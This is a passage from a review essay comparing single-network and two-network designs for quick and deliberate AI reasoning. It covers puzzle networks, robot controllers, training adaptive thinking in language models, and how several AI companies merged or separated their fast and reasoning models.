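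Building separate fast and slow parts is practical if someone already knows a good slow method. FastDownward solved easy kinds of planning problem in about a tenth of a second but ran out of time on 94% of problems of the hardest kind. Within 200 seconds, the exact colouring program solved every solvable graph with 10 points but only 5% of those with 20. Better programs can colour graphs of that size quickly, so an engineer who writes the slow part by hand is also responsible for its quality. Expert iteration reduces this burden because the network improves a fairly simple search, but most of the training time is spent running that search to produce examples. Distillation into a smaller network saves computation but loses some strength. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a smaller network that learned from the main one was rated 378 points lower with the same number of searches.

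Flexibility depends on where engineers draw the boundary between the fast and slow parts. The grid version of SOFAI could change solvers at every move, so it mixed quick and slow decisions within one trip. The planning version handed over whole problems. SOFAI-LM could pass its failed attempts to the reasoning model, which helped with repairing programs but hurt performance on graph colouring. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a faulty program usually needs one local change, while a bad colouring may need a fresh start. A single model that reasons in text always has its earlier attempts in its context, and this result suggests they can hinder it as well as help.

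The evidence on adaptivity is mixed. SOFAI learned when its fast solver was good enough and relied on it less when it was not. When the fast solver never moved at random, it sometimes went round in circles, and reflection led the module to call the slow solver more often. But SOFAI adapted only within one task, under rules that people had written. SOFAI-LM needs a new checker and new feedback rules for each new kind of problem. Expert iteration adapts its quick judgment to what the search finds, but it does not adapt how much it deliberates. The Hex program ran 10,000 simulations whether or not the best move was obvious. Khandelwal and colleagues plan to have SOFAI-LM learn when to change solvers and how many attempts to allow.

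## Direct comparisons of one network with two

SOFAI's designers tested it only against its own solvers. Other researchers have compared one network with two. Their comparisons are most careful for puzzle solving and less careful for robot control, and very few involve language models.

### What has to be equal

In a fair comparison, both designs have the same training data, total parameters, computation per answer and amount of tuning. Matching both parameters and computation is hard. Suppose a single network has 10 million parameters and runs seven times to produce an answer. A two-network design with the same total could have 5 million parameters in each network. If each of its seven runs uses only one network, it does half as much computation. Doubling the size of its two networks would match the computation but give it twice as many parameters as the single network.

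When training examples are scarce, a network with more parameters may overfit, memorising the examples and doing badly on new problems. A two-network design can therefore do worse in a comparison because it is too big for its data, even if dividing it in two does no harm.

Tuning can matter as much as design. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) found a flaw in how an earlier project prepared its training mazes. The code made extra mazes by rotating and reflecting the originals along with their solutions, but where a maze had several equally short paths, the new solution could mark a different path from the one the test counted as correct. After they fixed this and adjusted the training settings, the same network solved 94.5% of test mazes at its best, compared with a published 85.3%. Results also varied by chance, as two of these training runs, identical except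 for their random starting points, ended at 72.1% and 93.8%.

### A slow module and a fast one

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, HRM, that solves puzzles such as Sudoku without writing any text. It has about 27 million parameters, most of them in two small transformers, a slow module and a fast module. Each module has its own memory of the puzzle.

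1. The fast module updates its memory, using the puzzle, its own previous state and the slow module's state.
2. After two such updates, the slow module updates its memory from the fast module's result.
3. After two rounds of this, an output layer reads a completed grid from the slow module's memory.
4. Both memories carry over into another pass, which starts from the state the last one reached.

During training, the program compares the grid with the correct solution after every pass and adjusts the parameters, so the network learns to improve whatever state it is given. A small extra layer learns to predict whether stopping or continuing is more likely to end in a correct answer, which allows training on a puzzle to stop early. In tests, the network usually runs all 16 passes.

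Wang and colleagues intended the slow module for abstract planning and the fast one for detailed computation. They use the terms System 1 and System 2 for the decision about how many passes to run, although the split between the slow and fast modules also resembles the one between System 2 and System 1. They cite evidence that automatic and deliberate thinking use overlapping brain circuits, and suggest that the brain varies how long those circuits run.

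HRM needs both modules to give any answer, even its quickest. It gives quick answers by stopping early and deliberate ones by continuing, with the same parameters, so in that respect it already has a shared design. Comparing HRM with a one-module version therefore tests whether planning and detailed work need separate parameters, which is a narrower question than whether quick and deliberate answers need them.

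### Which parts of HRM mattered

HRM drew attention for scoring about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues trained it on only about a thousand tasks, with no text, and it beat several much larger language models of the time.

ARC Prize, which runs a competition on these puzzles, then tested HRM on tasks that were not public. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a verified score of 32%, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. The two designs did equally well with a single pass. HRM did better with more passes, but the transformer stayed within about 5 percentage points even though nobody had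 tuned it and it used less computation.

Repeating the whole process mattered much more. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. So practice at refining answers improved the network's first answer, as distillation does, although nobody had trained it to copy a slower process.

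ARC Prize also found that HRM cannot attempt a puzzle whose examples were not in its training data, which seriously limits its adaptivity. When it answers, the network receives the new grid and a label identifying the puzzle, but not the puzzle's example pairs. It must have learned during training what that label means.

### One network in both roles

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), a paper from Samsung, proposed a simpler network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The paper interprets HRM's two memories without appealing to the brain. The slow memory holds the current proposed answer, and the fast one holds the reasoning behind it. TRM keeps both memories but updates them with a single two-layer network. It revises the reasoning six times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous reasoning. Then it revises the answer once, without the puzzle as an input. The presence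 or absence of the puzzle distinguishes the two tasks, so one set of parameters can handle both.

The table gives the share of very hard Sudokus that each version solved, after training on 1,000 puzzles and many reshuffled copies of them.

| Version | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% |
| TRM with a separate network for each role | 10 million | 82.4% |
| TRM with one network | 5 million | 87.4% |
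| TRM with one network of four layers and fewer repetitions | 10 million | 79.5% |

A single network scored 5 percentage points higher than two, with half the parameters and the same computation per answer. This supports Jolicoeur-Martineau's conclusion that one network is enough, but it doesn't show that sharing parameters is better in itself. When both designs had 10 million parameters and did a similar amount of computation, the two networks scored 82.4% and the single, deeper network scored 79.5%. The smaller single network (TRM) most likely did better because it overfits less when it has only 1,000 puzzles to learn from.

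Versions of TRM with 7 million parameters also beat HRM on hard mazes (85.3% against 74.5%) and ARC-AGI-1 (44.6% against 40.3%). But the two models differ in many ways besides the number of networks, including how far back through the computation the training signal travels. Changing that alone raised TRM's Sudoku score from 56.5% to 87.4%.

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, ran a fairer test, comparing shared and separate modules with equal numbers of parameters in the same training pipeline. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting patterns in Conway's Game of Life. The two did almost equally well on arithmetic puzzles.

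Training details had far larger effects. In the arithmetic puzzles, the network had to fill in missing operators to reach a given total. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained two versions with the same number of repeated steps, differing only in which of those steps the training signal passed through. On totals outside the training range, one version solved 71.2% and the other 17.9%. For puzzles like these, an engineer would probably gain more from working on training than from choosing between one module and two.

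Repetition is harder to do without than a second module. A network without a loop solved 18.3% of the Sudokus in Shakhvalieva and colleagues' tests, where even HRM solved half. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), HRM and plain looped transformers both moved closer to the solution over 16 steps, while two networks without this kind of loop made no progress. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), which describes a successor with one shared module, notes that later analyses attribute HRM's results more to repetition than to hierarchy.

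However, the loop sometimes contributes little to an answer. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that TRM reached most of its final accuracy on those puzzles at the first step. Voting among the answers to about a thousand rotated and recoloured versions of each puzzle added about 11 points. Part of what looks like deliberation in the ARC scores therefore comes from a good first answer and from voting.

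None of these networks is close to the current best on ARC-AGI-2. TRM scored 7.8%, while the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. That system runs several copies of one language model, which write and test programs that transform the grids, and a further step inspects and revises their solutions. The small networks are useful here because researchers can retrain them many times and change one part at a time, which is rarely affordable with a large language model.

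### Two memories without two networks

Having two memories mattered more to TRM's performance than having two networks. When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave TRM a single memory, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 71.9%, because the network then had to store its answer and its reasoning in the same place.

Glass and colleagues found a way to manage with one memory. In their network, each number in the memory is a running average of the network's outputs. Some numbers change completely at every step, while others change so slowly that they still reflect outputs from 30 steps earlier. The update is

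*new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network's output*

where *a* is 1 for the fastest numbers and 1/49 for the slowest. The network reads all of them, but the output layer reads only the slower half. An idea therefore has to persist over many steps before it affects the answer.

With equal data, parameters and computation, and with TRM's settings tuned at least as thoroughly, their best scores on the Sudokus were 92.1% for this network and 88.3% for TRM. By the end of training, the new network had fallen to 91.2% and TRM to 77.3%. The new network also did better on a mixed set of pencil puzzles, 84.7% to 76.3%, and the two did about equally well on mazes. When Glass and colleagues removed the averaging, so that every number changed completely at each step, the new network's Sudoku score dropped to 55.0%. With averaging at a single speed, it was 81.9%.

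HRM's hierarchy seems to be useful because some of its memory changes slowly, which doesn't require a second network or a second memory. In the Common Model of Cognition, partial results also have to last longer than the steps around them.

One result, however, favors the two-module design. Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, adapted HRM's two modules to predict text and compared them with a single transformer block applied repeatedly. Both networks had about 1.2 billion parameters. Han measured their average loss in predicting the next token, in units called nats, where lower is better. The two-module network reached 4.18, while the single block plateaued at about 7.6 in all five runs. This means the two-module network gave the correct next token about 30 times as much probability on average.

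A gap that large suggests the single block failed to train properly. Han describes the two-module network as a repeated block with several additions, including the second speed and a gate that limits how much the memory changes at each step. Glass and colleagues' single network also failed until they slowed its memory down. Han's experiment therefore shows that simply repeating a block predicts text poorly, but a single block with a similar gate might have closed much of the gap. An ordinary four-layer transformer with no loop did slightly better than the two-module network under equal settings, and slightly worse after each was tuned separately.

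### Robots with one controller or two

Several companies give their robots two networks because a robot's surroundings, unlike a puzzle, change while a network is working. A robot hand closing on a slipping cup has to adjust many times a second, and a large network that can understand an instruction such as "put the cup by the sink" is too slow for that.

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, introduced a controller called Helix in February 2025. Its larger network, with 7 billion parameters, processes camera images and the instruction seven to nine times a second and summarises them as a list of numbers. The smaller network, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest summary with fresh images and sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, is similar and has about 2.2 billion parameters in total. The part that interprets images and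 language has 1.34 billion parameters and runs 10 times a second, while the other part produces 120 movements a second. In both designs the two networks train together, so errors in movement lead to adjustments in both.

Both companies call the large network System 2 and the small one System 1, but the names fit only loosely. The large network in these designs is slow because of its size, and it produces its summary without working through intermediate steps. Comparing this kind of two-network controller with a single network is mostly about how to combine understanding with quick reactions, and provides little evidence about deliberation.

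In 2025, Hao Chen, Jiaming Liu and colleagues built Fast-in-Slow, a controller whose fast and slow parts share some layers. The slow part is a large network that runs occasionally to interpret the scene. The fast part is that network's last few layers, which run more often, using the whole network's latest result and fresh sensor readings. The table compares Fast-in-Slow with two other controllers on simulated tasks. CogACT has a separate network for movements. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a single transformer with a distinct set of parameters for movements.

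| Controller | Average success | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-in-Slow | 69% | 21.9 |
| CogACT | 61% | 9.8 |
| π0 | 55% | 13.8 |

On real robots, Fast-in-Slow beat the best earlier controller by about 11 points. It was both more accurate and faster, so sharing layers did not slow it down. But its fast part also received three-dimensional measurements of the scene, and the three controllers were trained differently. The result shows that sharing can work well, but not how much of the gain came from it.

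OneTwoVLA, which Fanqi Lin and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to a test of deliberation. It is a single model built on π0 that decides at each moment whether to act or to reason in text. For example, it reasons when it finishes a stage of a task or detects a mistake. While acting, it keeps using its most recent written reasoning, so the text works as a memory. It succeeded in 87% of trials on three long tasks (cooking a tomato and egg dish, preparing a hotpot and mixing cocktails). That was 30 percentage points more than π0 alone and 24 more than a two-model system in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the steps and π0 carried them out.

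Lin and colleagues found that the separate planner sometimes gave the controller instructions it could not carry out, because neither model had learned what the other could do. This is a drawback of strictly separating the two. However, Gemini and π0 had not been trained together, whereas Figure and NVIDIA train their two networks jointly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against combining separately trained models than against using two networks.

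OneTwoVLA's weakness is that the robot stops for two to three seconds each time it reasons. The pause is harmless while a pan is heating, but a walking robot might fall. Figure has moved further toward separate networks. In January 2026 it added a third network to Helix, with 10 million parameters, which keeps the whole body balanced and runs 1,000 times a second. Figure demonstrated the new version on household jobs but did not publish a comparison with a single network.

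### Language models that learn when to think

Language models trained to reason at length often do so even on easy questions, which wastes computation. AdaptThink, a method published in 2025 by Jiajie Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, trains one model to choose for each question whether to write a long chain of thought first. To skip it, the model begins with the marker that closes its thinking section, then writes a short solution.

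AdaptThink uses reinforcement learning. It first records how often the original model answers each training question correctly when it thinks. It then scores every new response by

*advantage = (0.05 if it skips thinking) + (1 if it is correct) − (the original model's average score on that question)*

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the original model gets a question right 90% of the time when it thinks, and 88% when it doesn't. Responses that skip thinking have an average advantage of 0.88 + 0.05 − 0.90 = 0.03, while those that think average zero, so the model learns to skip. On a harder question where the rates are 60% and 30%, skipping averages −0.25, and the model learns to think.

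The original model almost never skips thinking, so at first there would be nothing to reward. Zhang and colleagues solved this by making half of the responses to each training question start with the closing marker.

The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems, the harder MATH-500 and the AIME 2024 competition problems. Each cell shows accuracy and the average number of tokens.

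| Version | Word problems | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, always thinks | 79.0%, 978 | 80.6%, 4,887 | 29.4%, 12,073 |
| Original, never thinks | 69.8%, 280 | 67.2%, 658 | 14.0%, 2,190 |
| AdaptThink, chooses | 83.1%, 480 | 82.0%, 1,782 | 31.0%, 6,679 |

AdaptThink shortened responses by 53% on average and raised accuracy by 2.4 points. It skipped thinking on 87% of the word problems and 40% of the AIME problems. A version with 7 billion parameters skipped thinking on nearly all of the word problems but only about 6% of the AIME problems.

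The model saves tokens by choosing well when to think, but this probably doesn't explain its gain in accuracy. Choosing a mode can be more accurate than always thinking only on questions where thinking makes answers worse. The extra training more likely improved the model's answers in both modes. A fairer comparison would have given the always-thinking version the same amount of reward training.

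The "never thinks" version also deliberates under the definition based on intermediate steps. It averages 280 tokens on word problems and over 2,000 on AIME problems, and much of that text consists of intermediate steps. AdaptThink therefore chooses between short and long deliberation, and these results don't show how well one model could choose between deliberating and answering immediately.

AdaptThink's reward applies the same penalty to thinking whether it takes 500 tokens or 12,000, so it favors thinking only when that raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. Under the theory of metareasoning, the penalty would instead grow with each step. A fixed penalty is simple and works well for choosing a mode, but it doesn't reward the model for stopping early once it has started to think.

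In the Microsoft project *Native Hybrid Thinking Models*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) taught a model when to think by comparing its answers with and without thinking, instead of penalizing thinking. They first trained the model on examples of both modes. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each question in each mode. The procedure rewarded choosing the mode with the higher average score, and also rewarded the better answers within each mode. This works for open-ended requests as well as mathematics, as long as the answers can be scored.

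Jiang and colleagues also measured how often the model chose the mode that did better on a given question, which they call Hybrid Accuracy. Subtracting this figure from one gives the share of problems sent to the wrong process, which is close to the quantity needed for the earlier allocation example. Hybrid Accuracy doesn't measure how serious those mistakes are. Jiang and colleagues report that their models outperform existing models of both types while using much less computation.

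These successes can hide a conflict between the two modes when one network learns both. Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026), in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied the kind of training that Alibaba used to combine the modes in its Qwen3 models. They trained models on 1,500 long solutions to Olympiad-level problems together with between 375 and 6,000 short solutions to school problems. The more short solutions they added, the worse the model did on hard problems in its thinking mode. Alternating between the two types throughout training gave the best average results, 20.8% on the hard problems and 69.5% on the easy ones, but did not remove the conflict.

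Separate networks would avoid this failure of modularity. But Cao and colleagues' experiment was small, and the two sets differed in both problem difficulty and solution length. Its results may overstate the conflict that would occur in a model with far more varied training.

AdaptThink, Jiang and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues all present ways to train a single model. To compare the designs directly, researchers would need to train two specialised models and a router on the same data as a single model, with the same total number of parameters, and measure accuracy against computation. The language results show that one model can learn to allocate deliberation well, but without such a test we don't know whether two would do better.

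### What a deadline changes

In puzzles and language, one network has mostly matched or beaten two, and the exceptions are small or have other plausible explanations. Robots are different because they have to act within a fixed time. A controller that makes 200 separate decisions a second has 5 milliseconds for each. A network with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. If the robot's processor can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from memory, one pass through the network takes at least 14 milliseconds, however well it has been trained. A network with 80 million parameters needs about 0.2 milliseconds. The network that makes the fast decisions therefore has to be small, too small to hold everything a robot needs to know about language and objects.

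A large network has more time to compute if it produces several movements at once. GR00T N1 takes about 64 milliseconds to generate 16 movements, which last 133 milliseconds at 120 a second. The robot moves smoothly, but for most of that time it follows a plan based on old images. In 2025, Kevin Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence showed how a robot can compute its next group of movements while it carries out the current one, and join the two without a jerk. With this method, a single large model can handle quick jobs such as lighting a match, but it still can't react to a surprise in less time than one pass takes.

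A hard time limit thus favours a short path from the sensors to the motors that can keep running while slower processing continues. A separate small network provides this. Fast-in-Slow shows that the short path can also consist of layers from the large network, so the time limit rules out running the whole network for every movement but not sharing parameters. OneTwoVLA shares almost everything, and the robot has to stop while it reasons.

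Language models face a less strict version of the same limit, because each token costs money. When AdaptThink skips thinking, it writes fewer tokens, but each one still takes a full pass through the same network. A separate fast model could be a tenth of the size and cost about a tenth as much per token. That saving may outweigh the benefits of sharing one network if most requests are easy enough for the smaller model and the router rarely sends it a hard one.

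## What AI companies chose and later changed

AI companies weigh that saving against the benefits of sharing one model when they release a product, and several have changed their minds. Anthropic has used one model for both quick and deliberate answers since early 2025, but has changed who decides when it deliberates. Alibaba combined the two kinds of answer in one model, then separated them three months later. OpenAI began with two models and a router to choose between them, then merged the models after a year.

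### Anthropic: from a switch to a model that decides

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a standard mode that answered at once and an extended mode that wrote a chain of thought first. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it was the first such hybrid on the market. Both modes cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million tokens written, including those in the chain of thought, so a deliberate answer cost more only because the model wrote more. Developers could cap the thinking at any number of tokens up to 128,000.

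Anthropic justified the design by comparing it with people, who use "a single brain" for quick responses and reflection. The argument is weak because dual-process theorists also believe that each person has one brain, and they disagree with their critics only about how it works. Anthropic's practical reasons were better. Users would not notice a change of model, and developers could write much the same prompts for both modes.

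In this first version, someone outside the model still decided whether it should think. Anthropic began letting the model decide in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, in a feature called adaptive thinking. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the developer now sets only a general level of effort, and the model assesses each request. It may answer a simple factual question directly but reason at length about a software bug.

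| Effort level | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Low | Thinks as little as possible and skips thinking on simple tasks |
| Medium | Thinks moderately and may skip thinking on simple requests |
| High | Thinks on most requests that benefit from it |
| Xhigh | Thinks more readily and in more depth than at high |
| Max | Thinks most readily and in most depth, with no limit on length |

The model can skip thinking at any level, including max. When it uses a series of tools, it usually does most of its reasoning at the start and may do none after a routine result, so its deliberation is flexible within a single task. Anthropic advises developers to use their own requests to measure how often the model thinks and whether the answers improve.

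The effort level is part of the network's prompt, so the same parameters process both the question and the instruction about how hard to work on it. One network can therefore change how much it deliberates halfway through a task. To save money, Anthropic's servers can store their processing of the early part of a conversation and reuse it, but changing the effort level changes the prompt and makes the stored work unusable. In one example, a program sent the opening of a novel and asked three questions about it. The servers reused their work on 3,546 tokens for the second question, but had to process them all again for the third because the program had lowered the effort from medium to low. Anthropic is now testing a way to change the effort for a single message without losing the stored work.

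Developers can no longer switch thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request to disable thinking or give it a fixed budget returns an error. The model can still answer without thinking when it judges that thinking would not help, but developers cannot guarantee that it will.

The previous version usually followed an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests the same instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. If a developer has set a tight limit on response length, the model may use all of it on thinking and stop before writing any answer. Anthropic recommends lowering the effort level or raising the limit. Letting the model set how much it deliberates spares developers a difficult decision, but it makes the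 cost and delay of each request harder to predict.

### Alibaba: a merger and a split

Alibaba's Qwen team started 2025 with a similar ambition. Junyang Lin, then its technical lead, recalls in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* (2026) that the ideal was a single system that would work out from each request how much to think. Qwen3, released in April 2025, was a step toward it. Alibaba trained the largest Qwen3 models in four stages to both reason and converse.

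1. In a "cold start", the model learned to imitate long written solutions.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers to problems such as mathematics and coding.
3. In "thinking mode fusion", it learned from a mixture of examples with and without a chain of thought. A tag in the user's message told it which kind of response to give.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered a much wider range of tasks, such as following instructions about format and using tools.

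Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 gives the scores of the 32-billion-parameter model in its thinking mode after each of the last three stages.

| After stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, reasoning | 83.8% | 68.4% |
| 3, fusion | 81.9% | 67.2% |
| 4, general tasks | 81.4% | 65.7% |

The measured loss from merging was small. The model lost two to three points on hard problems while improving at general tasks. Alibaba suspected that the broader range of training tasks had weakened its specialised skills, and accepted the loss. Cao and colleagues' small experiment suggests that learning to give short answers can also weaken such skills. The table cannot separate the two causes, because stage 3 introduced the new tasks and the new mode together.

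After the merger, the model could also use an unfinished chain of thought when a program interrupted it and told it to answer, although nobody had trained it to do so. Alibaba attributed this to the fusion stage, in which the model had learned to answer both after a full chain of thought and after none. Developers could therefore limit how long the model thought, and a higher limit usually produced a better answer.

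In July 2025, Alibaba replaced its merged models with separate Instruct and Thinking models. It did this for the 235-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models, then in early August released a pair with 4 billion parameters each (Willison, 2025). The largest merged model had scored 24.7% on the 2025 AIME without thinking and 81.5% with it. The new Instruct model scored 70.3% and the Thinking model 92.3%.

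Those gains are far too large to be only a recovery of what was lost in merging. Alibaba had spent three more months improving its training, and the quick model gained the most. It very probably did so by writing out its working in the answer itself, as the models in the AdaptThink experiments did when they skipped thinking.

The split helped with training. It did not reduce the compute needed per token for quick answers, because each new model was as large as the one it replaced. Lin writes that data is a harder problem than the one people tend to worry about, which is whether one network can technically support both modes. Customers want an instruct model to be brief, follow a format exactly and respond quickly. A thinking model has to spend more tokens on difficult problems and explore alternatives. If the mixed training data is not carefully chosen, Lin says, the thinking becomes bloated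 and indecisive, and the quick answers become less crisp and reliable. With two models, the team could work on each set of problems without disturbing the other.

Customers' needs also mattered. Many businesses used Qwen for large batches of routine work, such as labelling records or rewriting text, and had no use for a thinking mode, so merging the modes brought them little benefit even if it had few drawbacks.

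Lin still considers merging the two modes the right idea, but admits that the team "did not get everything right". He thinks a successful merger needs a smooth range of effort rather than two "awkwardly stitched personalities" in one network. Alibaba returned to a merged design in February 2026 with Qwen3.5, which thinks by default but lets developers turn thinking off. The split looks like a response to a difficult training problem more than a settled view about architecture.

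### OpenAI: a router between two models

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users had to pick from a list of models that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". GPT-5 replaced the list with a fast model, a reasoning model and a router. According to the GPT-5 system card, the router chose between the models based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it required tools, and requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data that included how often users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. OpenAI said it planned to combine the two models soon.

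Goldman (2025) writes in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many customers thought GPT-5 was already a single model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) had described it as "a unified system that knows when to respond quickly and when to think longer", which would fit either a single model or a router that chooses between models.

The router greatly increased the use of reasoning models. Willison (2025) quotes Altman as saying that the share of free users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Before the router, then, more than nine in ten Plus subscribers did not use the reasoning models they were paying for on a given day. Some surely had only easy questions, but many probably did not know which model to choose. The figures count people, not questions, so they do not show how often the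 router chose correctly.

The router was out of action for much of GPT-5's first day, although both models were working, and Altman said the failure may have made GPT-5 seem less capable, as 9to5Mac (2025) reported. Users also complained that they had lost control over which model they got, and many missed an older model, GPT-4o. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman he suspected that the router sometimes sent parts of one request to different models, whose answers contradicted each other, but he could not confirm it. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it also let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking.

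On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for users of its free plan and of Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say this was "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a *WIRED* report in which an unnamed source said that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Sending more questions to those models was also expensive. OpenAI told *WIRED* that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience, and that the router might return when the technology improved.

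The router may still have judged correctly which questions were hard, because even a router that judges difficulty perfectly can lose users if they dislike waiting more than they value a better answer. In the earlier allocation example, the slow process stops being worthwhile even on hard problems if the penalty for using it roughly triples, from 20 units to 61. OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026 because users preferred faster responses, and shortened it again in February.

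Besides sorting messages by difficulty, the router had sent those that showed signs of psychological distress to a model better suited to respond. An advantage of a separate router is that engineers can add such a rule without retraining the models. But when OpenAI removed the router for free users, it removed this rule too. OpenAI defended the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests than earlier models, so the fast model now had to respond to these messages itself.

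### How OpenAI merged the models

Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the software company Anyscale, told Goldman that a system of several models lets a company upgrade one at a time. OpenAI did this in March 2026, when it released GPT-5.3 Instant for ChatGPT's quick answers on 3 March and GPT-5.4 Thinking for its deliberate ones two days later. On 16 March it adjusted the Instant model's tone again without announcing any change to the Thinking model.

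The same independence meant that the two models could develop different styles. OpenAI merged them in August 2026, citing consistency as one reason. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that a user who asks for more effort should feel that the model is taking extra time, not that a different model with its own style has taken over. Plus and Pro subscribers got one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both Instant and deeper answers, with a slider to set how much it thinks. Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a Think button that makes the same model reason for longer.

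OpenAI took almost exactly a year to carry out its plan for a single model. During that year, it separately changed its allocation method, as the table shows.

| Date and users | Source of quick and deliberate answers | Who decides when to deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, all users | Two models | A router |
| December 2025, free and Go | Two models | The user |
| March 2026, paid plans | Two models | The user, with optional automatic switching |
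| August 2026, Plus and Pro | One model, Sol | The user, with a slider |
| August 2026, free and Go | One model, Luna | The user, with a button |

OpenAI and Anthropic now both use shared parameters, but they allocate deliberation differently. With Anthropic's models, developers set a level, and the model decides within it whether to think at all. ChatGPT relies more on the user. When GPT-6 arrived in the app in October 2026, OpenAI told Plus and Pro subscribers in *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* that Instant would not move to a higher level for a complex request, even if they wrote "think harder". It could still switch automatically for safety. Business customers have a setting that lets Instant use extra thinking without being asked.

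According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol powers four levels in ChatGPT, from Instant to Extra High, and its successor, GPT-6.2, is replacing it at those levels. A fifth level, Pro, runs on a larger model, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, then add what it finds. The quick and deliberate parts of such a response overlap, which would be much harder if a router had to choose one model at the start.

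Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software have up to seven settings for how much the models reason, from "none" to "max". OpenAI recommends "none" for work where fractions of a second matter, such as voice or sorting messages into categories. Within a setting, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones, so the setting only partly determines how much they reason. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and its reasoning guide, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the two GPT-6.2 models do not.

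### DeepSeek and Google

DeepSeek moved from separate models to a shared one about a month after Alibaba, which was building similar models for similar customers, did the opposite. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered V3 for ordinary answers and R1 for reasoning. In August 2025 it released V3.1, a single model with a thinking and a non-thinking mode. The two names that developers had used to reach the separate models now led to the two modes of V3.1.

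Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Flash in April 2025 as a single model that could answer with or without thinking first. Developers could turn thinking off by setting its thinking budget to zero. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro always kept at least a small budget. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, replaced the budgets with thinking levels and also had no way to turn thinking off.

All three American companies have removed the "no thinking" option from their top models but kept it, at least for a time, on cheaper ones. A likely explanation is that customers who want an immediate answer to a simple request seldom pay for the most expensive model. Dropping the option also leaves a company with one fewer mode to train and test.

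### Reading the choices as evidence

These histories show that a shared design works at very large scale, since ChatGPT had a billion weekly users when OpenAI merged its models. ChatGPT had run on two models and a router for a year, so that design was workable too, though it had some problems.

These changes are weak evidence about which design is better, because each time a company changed its design, it also changed the model, the training data and often the price. The results would also support opposite conclusions. Alibaba's scores rose after it separated the modes, while OpenAI reported fewer factual errors from the merged GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5 Instant. A simpler explanation for both improvements is that newer models are better than older ones.

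The movement toward shared models is some evidence in their favor, because the same team at Alibaba tried the alternative and then returned to them. But the companies study one another's products and hire one another's staff, so they did not choose the design independently. Their reasons were also partly commercial. OpenAI withdrew the router because of delay, and Alibaba offered a separate quick model partly to serve batch customers.

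Outsiders often cannot tell which design a product uses. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, pointed out to Goldman that OpenAI had never said how GPT-4 worked, so it might also have had a router. The public still relies on OpenAI's word that one model supplies both ChatGPT's Instant and High answers.

### The routing that remains

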